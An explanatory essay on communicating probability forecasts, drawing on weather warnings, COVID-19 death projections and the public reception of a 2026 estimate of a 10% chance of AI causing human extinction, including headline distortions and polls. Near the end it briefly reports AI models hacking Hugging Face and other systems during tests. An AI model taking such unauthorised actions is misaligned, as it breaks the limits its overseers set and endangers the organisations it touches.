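False alarms explain part of this gap. The researchers counted as a false alarm any forecast that favored what turned out to be the wrong choice, including failures to warn. In their statistical model, after ten more false alarms, the odds that people departed from the default when the forecast favored doing so fell by about 40% if they saw the probability and by about 60% if they saw only the advice. In a second study, explaining how the advice was calculated did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

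Adding probabilities may improve tornado warnings too. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people trusted warnings with probabilities more than the standard warning, which only outlines the area at risk. With probabilities, they also better understood how likely a tornado was.

These results favour publishing "a 10% chance of catastrophe" over "AI is going to cause a catastrophe", because a decade without a catastrophe would contradict only the second statement. But the players saw an outcome after every round, and readers of an AI estimate get no such practice.

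A low probability can also discourage people from acting when they should. In earlier versions of the salting game, where salting was worthwhile at a 17% chance of freezing, people who also saw a freezing chance of about 17–23% made worse decisions, salting less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. A 4% estimate of catastrophe could similarly lead readers to think they needn't do anything, even as it protects the forecaster's reputation. The forecaster can reduce this danger by stating what precautions would be worth taking at 4%.

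### The New York blizzard of January 2015

On 26 January 2015, the National Weather Service predicted 20 to 30 inches of snow for New York City and warned that the storm could be historic. Governor Andrew Cuomo shut the subway, which had never before closed because of snow, and officials banned most driving, but Central Park got only 9.8 inches.

Parts of Long Island and Boston got about two feet of snow, but New York was near the storm's western edge, where a small change in the storm's path made a large difference in snowfall. The computer models had disagreed about that path, and some had predicted much less snow for the city. The official range of 20 to 30 inches left out those lower amounts, and the public mostly heard a single prediction of two feet or more.

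Gary Szatkowski ran the Weather Service office covering Philadelphia and much of New Jersey, where forecasts had also been far too high. He offered "my deepest apologies" on Twitter that night to officials and the public, who had made hard decisions based on the forecast. Louis Uccellini, the head of the Weather Service, said afterwards that the agency needed to communicate uncertainty better.

It was reasonable to apologise for the forecast, since a range that leaves out a plausible result is too narrow. Such openness can also help. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) says that transparency from agencies can reduce scepticism and increase trust. Closing the subway, however, might have been justified even with a forecast of "probably two feet, but possibly less than ten inches", because trapping passengers on a buried line could do far more harm than losing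 a night of service.

AI risk estimates can lose their range in the same way. If a researcher says "between 1% and 10%, depending mostly on how fast AI advances", a journalist may put only "10%" in the headline. If a decade then passed without the event, people would remember the headline. This is another reason to state one overall figure beside the range.

### Why some forecasters overstate the chance of rain

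Szatkowski apologised for a false alarm, but weather forecasters often worry more about missing an event. LeClerc notes that they tend to predict severe weather too often because people see a miss as more serious and harmful than a false alarm.

The Weather Channel, a commercial forecaster, has overstated low chances of rain. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim found this bias when they compared its forecasts with the actual weather in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008). Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. He attributes this to people blaming the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but treating an unexpectedly dry day as good luck.

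A small change to the Brier score shows how large that difference in blame would have to be. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* and publishes *q*. The penalty is *q*² on a dry day, as usual, but *w* × (1 − *q*)² on a wet one, where *w* is how many times more a miss counts. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is:

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

If *w* is 1, the forecaster does best to publish *p*, the honest figure. Publishing 20% when *p* is 5% is the best choice only if *w* is 4.75, meaning that the forecaster expects nearly five times as much blame for surprise rain as for forecast rain that does not come.

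### Which way blame pushes AI estimates

Unequal blame could distort AI estimates in either direction. With the same *w* of 4.75, a researcher who believes 4% would publish about 17%. If a false alarm instead brought 4.75 times as much blame as a miss, the same researcher would publish about 0.9%. If two researchers who both believed 4% faced these opposite pressures, readers would see a nineteenfold difference between their estimates.

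A safety researcher or government adviser may fear having failed to warn people. Overstating the risk also does them little immediate harm if the forecast's deadline is decades away or if it has none. A scientist who expects many years without the event may instead fear looking foolish in each of them. A company may fear that a high estimate will bring regulation or frighten customers, although it can also make the company's technology sound powerful.

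The effect of blame also depends on how the event is defined. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have good reason to blame an expert who had said 0.1%, so blame alone would push forecasts of such a catastrophe up. After extinction, nobody would be left to blame the expert, so *w* is zero and the formula gives a published estimate of 0% whatever the forecaster believes.

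None of this shows that any particular person has skewed an estimate, and people who publish a p(doom) may care far more about being right than about blame. But an estimate isn't trustworthy just because its author risked something by giving it, since a different number might have been riskier for them.

### What weather forecasters have

Anyone can detect a bias like The Weather Channel's by saving a service's forecasts and comparing them with the weather. Suppose a service gives a 20% chance of rain on 50 days and it rains on three of them. If the forecasts were sound and the days independent, three or fewer wet days would occur less than 1% of the time. A few months of forecasts could reveal the bias, and the forecasters could start correcting it the next day. If the stated risk of an AI catastrophe were 20% and the true risk 5%, the outcome would probably not reveal the error, because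 the most likely outcome at either probability is no catastrophe.

Weather services also leave a public record, which Trainor's and Lim's teams could use to look up how many tornado warnings in each county had been false alarms. The record does little to inform the public directly, because the Weather Service doesn't routinely tell people that a warning was a false alarm or why, and people's guesses at the false alarm rate are far too low. But researchers can use it to check both the forecasters and the public's impression of them. AI estimates are scattered across interviews, surveys and social media, so an outsider would struggle to compile a comparable record even for one person.

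Most weather forecasts have small stakes. Even a needless trip to a tornado shelter usually takes less than an hour. Acting on a false alarm about AI could delay useful medicines and other products by years, and ignoring a correct warning could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.

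## Pandemic projections, where the forecast changed the outcome

Unlike a tornado warning, a warning about an epidemic can change the event it predicts, because people who hear it may stay at home and infect fewer others. If enough of them do, far fewer people die than predicted, and the forecast looks wrong because people listened to it. Such a forecast is called self-defeating. In medicine, defeating the forecast is often the aim. *Genetic tests as prophecy* points out that doctors hope to respond to a positive test in a way that prevents what it predicts.

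### Imperial College's two sets of figures

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published by Imperial College London on 16 March, estimated how many people COVID-19 would kill under different policies. It simulated people meeting at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. It assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

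| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart from others | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression: distancing for everyone plus other measures, switched on and off over two years | 5,600–120,000 | – |

The suppression range is wide because the researchers varied the infectiousness of the virus, the mix of measures and how early the government acted.

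They called the first scenario unlikely, and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without orders. The forecast of 510,000 deaths therefore depended on conditions they didn't expect. They used it as a baseline for comparing policies, and concluded that only suppression would keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. Britain went into national lockdown a week later.

Another modelling study projected 350,000 deaths in the United Kingdom with no measures and 50,000 under the strictest lockdown, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*.

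### How the condition got lost

Later in March, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths would probably stay below 20,000 with the measures then in place. The Federalist (2020) reported that he was "walking back his doomsday scenarios". The Indian outlet Madhyamam reported that Ferguson replied on Twitter that he hadn't substantially revised his estimates and that, if anything, the virus now seemed slightly more transmissible. According to The Washington Times (2020), he told critics that the 500,000 figure still applied to a country that took no steps against the virus. The American Institute for Economic Research explained that the 20,000 figure came from the original report. Both figures were in the same table, in different rows.

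The Federalist's article mentioned that the higher figures assumed no shutdown, so stating the condition isn't always enough. When two figures reach the public ten days apart, readers easily mistake the second for a correction of the first.

Other critics treated the no-action figure as a plain prediction. The Daily Wire's *Experts Finally Declare Imperial College Coronavirus Model That Predicted 2.2M Dead* called the model "way off". Jefferson and Heneghan, in *The ten worst Covid data failures*, listed the report's 500,000 deaths first. The Scottish outlet The Ferret checked a widely shared graphic that said Ferguson had predicted 500,000 British deaths, and rated it false.

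According to the same graphic, he had predicted 65,000 British deaths from swine flu in 2009, when 457 people died. That figure was the government's "reasonable worst case", based on his modelling. A reasonable worst case is a bad outcome for planners to prepare for, and the most likely outcome may be far milder. Imperial College London's *Annex 3 to Potential impact of behavioural and social interventions* (2020) makes this point, but only in a note added for publication. Nobody can check a worst case without a stated probability. A toll of 457 is unsurprising if planners gave 65,000 deaths a 1% chance, but it is some evidence against their estimate if they gave it a 50% chance. Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that the published projections hadn't made the likely risk clear to the public.

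### Which figures could be wrong

Ferguson's critics accused him of exaggerating. He could fairly answer that the condition for 510,000 deaths was never met, but this also means that nobody can check the number. The figures for the policy Britain adopted can be checked, and they were too low. Deaths in British hospitals passed 20,000 in late April 2020, only a month into the first lockdown. By March 2022 the official count was above 160,000, higher than anything in the report's suppression range. The later comparison is looser, because by then the government had relaxed and reimposed its measures and more infectious variants had arrived.

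Sweden is a more serious problem for the higher figure because it never ordered a national lockdown. Researchers at Uppsala University adapted the Imperial model to Sweden and projected 96,000 deaths. The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew* compares that projection with the actual toll of a little over 13,000 after a year, and concludes that the model failed its first real-world test. The test was imperfect because Swedes cut their contacts voluntarily and the government banned large gatherings. Still, Sweden shows that deaths can stay far below a no-action projection without a lockdown. Some of the gap in Britain probably also came from people protecting themselves rather than from government orders.

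*Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (NIHR Imperial BRC, 2020) estimated that 3.2 million people in 11 European countries would have died by 4 May 2020 without measures such as lockdowns. It concluded that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives, including 470,000 in the United Kingdom. The number of lives saved is the difference between the modelled death toll and the real one. If many people would have stayed at home anyway, the modelled toll is too high, and so is the number of lives credited to the measures.

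### A forecast that was simply wrong

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published its first COVID-19 model on 26 March 2020. Most early models simulated how the virus spreads. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that IHME chose a statistical approach because it thought these simulations handled changes in behaviour badly. IHME fitted a curve to reported deaths and assumed that social distancing would continue. The curve for daily deaths was a symmetric bell shape, so deaths were projected to fall as fast as they rose.

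In mid-April, IHME's central forecast was just over 60,000 American deaths by 4 August, with almost none after 5 May. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* notes that IHME's forecast of daily deaths was the lowest of the professional forecasts in a large collection. The actual death count passed 60,000 before the end of April and was above 150,000 by 4 August.

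IHME could point out that its condition had also failed, because some states began to reopen in late April. But COVID-19 usually takes weeks to kill, so most people who died in the first days of May had caught it before then. More than 1,000 Americans a day were still dying in those days, when the forecast had put deaths close to zero, so it had gone wrong before reopening could have made much difference. Deaths were also higher than forecast, whereas people heeding a warning would have made them lower.

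A group of experts did better by admitting how little they knew. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed experts five times between 16 March and 4 May about US COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Their combined central forecasts ran from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. The reported total, 336,802, was well above these but inside all five 90% ranges. The ranges were very wide (one started at 6,000 deaths), so this is a modest success. But on 16 March, a month before IHME forecast 60,000 deaths by August, the experts gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 by the end of the year.

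### What scoring thousands of forecasts showed

Most pandemic forecasts covered only the next few weeks and could be scored in bulk. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. The hub collected these forecasts from more than 90 teams. By May 2022 it held over 92 million individual predictions, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

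Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks. Their score penalised forecasts for wide ranges and for missing the outcome. They compared the models with a baseline whose central forecast was that next week's deaths would equal last week's.

- Ten of the 28 models, counting the baseline itself, did no better than the baseline.
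- An ensemble that combined the eligible models had 39% less error than the baseline. It was rarely the best forecast in any one case, but it was the most accurate overall.
- The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true number 90% of the time. For a later IHME model the figure was 59%, and for the worst model it was 31%.
- Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts for one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error was roughly three to four times the one-week error.

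The models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, so they were least reliable when the trend changed. In some waves, even the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true number less than 80% of the time.

The Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for every way that policy and behaviour might change. But most teams assumed a particular future, and only seven of the 28 models included an explicit assumption that behaviour would change. The same problem arises when averaging AI estimates. If one expert assumes strict new laws and another assumes none, the average of their estimates is not a forecast for either future.

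The later IHME model had 21% less error than the baseline, despite its narrow ranges. But the loss of accuracy over just 20 weeks is a reason to be modest about AI forecasts that run to 2100.

### Whether exaggeration works

If a warning can save lives by changing behaviour, a forecaster may be tempted to overstate the danger. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, showed why with a simple mathematical model. They divided a population into people who can catch a disease (*S*), people who have it (*I*) and people who have recovered or died. The number infected changes at the rate

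d*I*/d*t* = α*SI* − β*I*

where α is the contact rate and β is the rate at which people recover or die. In the standard model α is fixed. Record and Pershing let it fall when people saw many infections, or when they saw a forecast of a high peak.

In Record and Pershing's model, with the numbers they chose, reacting quickly to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and reacting to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. The peak fell further if the forecast was too high, but rose if it was too low because people relaxed. These results follow from the assumption that people react more strongly to worse forecasts, so they aren't evidence of how real people behave. Record and Pershing also warn that forecasts come in sequences and that trust builds or wears away over time, which their model leaves out.

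*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), by Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. Participants read different statements about COVID-19 models, then said how much they supported science and the use of models to guide policy.

*Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020) reports that, in the short term, messages that dwelt on the most frightening projections raised support for using the models by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science. Messages that acknowledged uncertainty were less persuasive. But Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* that reading about scientists reversing their projections was associated with lower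 trust in science. Forecasters who exaggerate are more likely to have to reverse their projections.

The effect of political attacks depended on who made them. When people read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, criticized the models, support for using them fell by 13%. Republican criticism did little to lower support and raised it among Democrats. Kreps and Kriner think people already expected Republicans to attack the models, so only Democratic criticism surprised them. If people react the same way to criticism of AI risk estimates, a safety researcher who dismisses a high estimate will reduce public trust in it more than a technology investor who does.

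Their advice on uncertainty is mixed. Kreps said that leaders can acknowledge a model's uncertainty without undermining confidence in science, but the paper's abstract warns that emphasising it can erode trust in some contexts. Other studies suggest the loss of trust is small. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 10,519 people, again found that giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, this time for COVID-19 statistics. A randomised trial on vaccine announcements, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found that sounding certain could help at first but do damage later if the certainty wasn't justified. In a German survey, *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, most people preferred to hear about scientific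 uncertainty. Such messages seemed especially good at persuading people who doubted the government's measures to comply with them.

More recent work describes lasting distrust but doesn't show how much of it came from missed forecasts. *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, a 2025 interview study of state and local health agencies in the United States, found that inaccurate and inconsistent predictions had left some officials sceptical of models in general. *Breaking Trust*, a 2026 review, cites a poll in which only 37% of Americans strongly trusted the National Institutes of Health. The review attributes the loss of trust to a combination of communication failures, and people had many other reasons to lose trust.

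*Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (November 2025) argues that health authorities often changed their messages without candidly explaining why, so people sometimes found them untruthful. A forecaster who lowers an AI risk estimate from 10% to 4% should therefore say what changed. The reason might be new evidence, a corrected mistake, or a new policy that means the condition behind the old estimate no longer holds.

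### What an AI estimate should assume about policy

Of the four things an estimate has to state, the condition is the one that Ferguson's critics lost. For AI, it should say what companies and governments are assumed to do. Suppose a researcher estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 under three policies:

| Assumed policy | Chance that it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
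| No action: companies drop their safeguards and nobody responds to warning signs | 10% | 15% |
| Present policy: today's laws and safeguards stay, with no major additions | 60% | 10% |
| Pause: governments stop the training of more capable models until 2035 | 30% | 2% |

The overall probability is 0.1 × 15% + 0.6 × 10% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 8%. A journalist could accurately quote this researcher as saying 15%, 10%, 8% or 2%. If the researcher said 15% before a pause and 2% after it, someone would probably report that the researcher had walked back a doomsday forecast.

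The researcher can make this harder by giving both figures in one sentence, such as "10% if present policy continues, and 2% with a pause until 2035." If governments order the pause, the 10% estimate no longer applies.

"No action" is a poor choice for the headline figure, because it is usually the least likely scenario and gives the highest number. Imperial's researchers said their no-action scenario was unlikely, but its figure was still the one people remembered. "Business as usual", the condition for the 21.5% in the Delphi study, is ambiguous. It could mean that today's rules stay frozen, or that governments keep responding to problems as they usually do. The expert panel's conditions specify how fast AI progresses but not how governments respond, so each panellist's answer also includes a guess about policy.

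### Claiming credit for a quiet decade

Forecasters whose warnings led to action may be tempted to say that the action is why nothing happened. They may be right, but the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence for it. Suppose a researcher warns of a 10% risk over ten years, governments respond, and the decade passes safely. Here are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Chance of a safe decade |
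|---|---|
| The risk was 10%, and the response cut it to 2% | 98% |
| The risk was 2% all along | 98% |
| The risk was 10%, and the response achieved nothing | 90% |

The safe decade is equally likely under the first and second explanations. It favours the first over the third by only 98 to 90, or about 1.1 to 1.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* describes a similar problem. A doctor predicts that a patient won't survive and withdraws life support, and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction even if the patient could have lived, so the doctor never learns of the mistake. A forecaster who credits every quiet year to the warning can't learn of a mistake either, because the year would also be quiet if the warning had been needless.

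Better evidence would come from comparing places that acted with places that didn't. Ferguson and colleagues cite the 1918 influenza pandemic, when American cities that closed schools, churches and bars early had fewer deaths overall. Infections rose again after the cities lifted their controls, further evidence that the controls had been working. For AI, researchers could compare companies or countries that adopted the same safeguard at different times to see whether serious incidents became rarer after each adoption. The forecaster should say beforehand which incidents to count and how many to expect without the safeguard.

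When a safeguard stops a model from doing something dangerous, researchers could also run a copy of the model without the safeguard in a sealed environment and see whether the copy carries out the action. To credit the warning as well as the safeguard, they would need dated records, such as minutes or draft laws, showing that the warning led someone to adopt the safeguard.

Even good evidence of this kind would cover only incidents much smaller than a catastrophe. A safeguard that halves the number of serious incidents may cut the risk of catastrophe by more than half or by hardly anything, depending on whether catastrophes would start in the same way. A forecaster who claims that a warning prevented a catastrophe has to argue separately that what reduced the incidents also reduced that risk.

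## How the public took a 10% extinction estimate in September 2026

Most research on how people read single-event probabilities is about rain, elections and epidemics. In September 2026, a 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction reached a mass audience, and pollsters surveyed Americans within days.

### From a post to a headline

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

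The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend. He replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally thought "it is >10% within the next decade". He also said the risk from existing models was low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

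The post was fairly precise for social media. Hubinger gave a deadline and made clear whose estimate it was, but he didn't state his assumptions about companies and governments. "More than 10%" has no upper limit, so it fits both 11% and 60%. "It" could refer to AI killing everyone or to AI becoming able to do so. He almost certainly meant that AI would kill everyone, but several headlines gave a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which is strictly the chance that AI becomes able to.

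The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included both the number and the ten-year limit. The CBS News and Slashdot (2026) headlines, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, left out the time limit. Maxwell's headline kept the time limit but dropped "more than". The first sentence of Maxwell's article also added a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post, "without proper safeguards".

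Other outlets dropped the number or changed the deadline. 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) replaced the percentage and the decade with "soon". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) put the 10% in a subheading but changed the deadline to "within the decade", which a reader could take to mean by 2030. Scribner wrote of a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a chance of one in a billion.

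The worst headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), attributed Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's deadline. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if the risk grows with time, so the headline more than doubled the estimate.

Of these seven headlines (excluding Scribner's phrase, which came from the article itself), five kept the 10% but only two kept the right deadline. They aren't a representative sample, but the deadline seems easy to leave out. By 20 September the commentator Craig Oliver had repeated a "ten per cent chance the technology will destroy us", with no date, in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?* (Oliver, 2026).

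The articles often gave more detail than their headlines. 650 KENI and The News International gave the full estimate. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, restated it as better than one in ten and noted that it was a personal estimate. Scribner told readers that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, which some commentators consider a reason not to publish them. The Associated Press report on Coxon gave no percentage, so its readers learned only that two current Anthropic employees agreed with him.

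### What the pollsters asked

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate.

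Those answers add up to 63%. Common Dreams described them as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026) described them as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers. The rest of the 63% called the risk moderate, which doesn't suggest they were terrified.

Two weeks later, 73% of Americans said they were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that its poll found most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though such harm can fall far short of extinction.

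Two earlier polls are useful for comparison. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In early summer 2026, a poll for the magazine The Argument asked voters how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | People surveyed | Answer | Share | Would someone who believes 10% give this answer? |
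|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% | Probably |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | No |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Probably |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Probably |

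The last column is a guess about how someone who fully accepted a 10% estimate would answer. That person would probably count among the worried in three of these polls, but not in The Argument's, because 10% isn't "likely". Much of the gap between 27% and 73% could therefore come from the wording. On 10 September, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who believes the risk is 10% could reasonably pick either answer.

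Questions about concern also conflate how likely an event is with how bad it would be. One person may be very concerned because they think extinction is probable, and another because they think even a 1% chance of it is terrible. They give the same answer even though their probability estimates differ by a factor of fifty or more.

YouGov checked whether its 2023 wording had made people more worried. Its second poll didn't assume that AI could end humanity, and didn't first ask about a pause in AI development. YouGov reported that 10% said it was impossible for AI to end the human race, but 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, almost the same as the 19% and 27% in the first poll. The result is stable, but it measures concern and can't be converted into a probability.

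### Liberals moved and conservatives didn't

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Other polls show a similar division. Public First found that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

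Hubinger's estimate can't explain much of the partisan division by itself, because conservatives could read the same number. People may have followed politicians. Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. In their experiments on COVID-19 models, Kreps and Kriner also found that the effect of criticism depended on the critic's party. But the division is older than the September statements. In an earlier YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology in general ending the human race.

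### Why the polls can't isolate the 10%

On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reported that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week. They may have, but the Public First and Quinnipiac polls can't show a rise because neither pollster published earlier results for the same extinction question. Concern was already growing long before Hubinger's post. YouGov (2025) found more people worried about AI ending the human race than in March of that year, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which used a survey from late June, showed a long-term increase in concern about AI.

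Quinnipiac repeated at least one question from before September. It found that 53% of people thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This suggests that the warnings didn't transform people's attitudes to AI, though their views about extinction may have changed. The 73% isn't comparable with the 80% whom Quinnipiac University (2026) found to be very or somewhat concerned about AI in the spring, because that question was about AI in general.

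A person who told Public First on 14 September that the risk was significant could also have been thinking of other recent events. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. Days after Hubinger's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that AI might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

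Later polls are even harder to connect with the estimate. In October, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People may think so because they worry about losing their jobs, as did one truck driver interviewed for the article.

Even a clear rise in worry wouldn't show that people had understood the number. A 10% estimate from an expert is alarming to someone who had thought extinction impossible. It should mildly reassure the 27% of voters who already called extinction likely, because they probably thought the risk was higher than 10%. If everyone understood the estimate and moved towards it, some people would become more worried and others less.

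The answer "likely" may not mean much either. In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters called extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both, fewer than one in ten of those who called extinction likely. Some of the 25% may think extinction is far off or that nothing can be done. Others may never have considered the question before and picked an answer they wouldn't act on.

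How people respond to a probability estimate also depends on whether they think the speaker believes it. About half of Public First's respondents said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. People who see the warnings as marketing have no reason to move towards a 10% estimate, even if they understand it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Hubinger is a researcher, but many people probably knew him only as someone from Anthropic.

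### When the public gives a number

The Forecasting Research Institute did ask the public for percentages a few months earlier. The smaller AI disaster in its survey was one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public gave this a 35% chance, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

The experts also thought that such an event, if it happens at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying that by 62% gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035, so the experts saw nearly as much risk in the next nine years as the public saw in the next 24. Both groups of forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

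People who seem very worried about extinction gave a lower probability than experts to a far smaller disaster, which could kill fewer people than a single airliner crash. This is the reverse of what the polls might suggest. Human extinction caused by AI by 2050 would also count as such a disaster, so if the public's 35% is a median, like the other two figures, at least half the sample should put extinction by then at 35% or less.

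The two results are compatible, because someone can consider a 5% chance of extinction a significant risk. But they show that people's answers in words are a poor guide to the probabilities they would give. Experts may also have given higher figures because they thought of more ways for AI to cause a mid-sized disaster, while many in the public may have pictured a robot uprising and found it unlikely. The panel answered in May and June, before Hubinger's post, so its figures can't show what people believed afterwards.

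### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the probabilities that audience members at a Harvard book talk gave before and after they heard a case for expecting AI catastrophe. At the talk, on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience had its turn to question him.

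About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies develop AI largely without outside intervention.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but a person could make that move by going from 59% to 61%. When the researchers gave each answer the middle value of its range, the average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

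| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers the most and gained the most confidence in them. The fall among the self-described experts comes from just two people, so it could easily be chance. The researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, which may have exaggerated the pattern, because someone who had just heard several new arguments might decide they had known little beforehand.

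This audience differed greatly from the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book about AI killing everyone, and their average estimate before the talk was already 50.5%. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The surveys at the talk also had no comparison group, and people who left early or skipped the second survey may have found the talk less convincing.

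Soares also had a stake in the result, because he was measuring the effect of his own talk. The answers were anonymous, and the paper openly describes its limits, including the pressure to agree with a speaker, but someone with no stake in the message should repeat the study.

The answer sheet shows how words can distort a probability. It labelled 5–20% "unlikely" and 20–40% "possible but unlikely", which makes the lower range sound impossible. A person who agreed with Hubinger and thought the true figure was about 12% would have had to tick "unlikely". The study shows that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of people already interested. It didn't test how they would have interpreted a 10% estimate in a headline.

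### The missing experiment

None of these polls or studies tested what people think "a 10% chance that AI kills all humans" means. Some readers probably take it as a share of people or of experts, as they do with rain and election forecasts. Nobody knows how many do, or whether readers would react differently to 1%.

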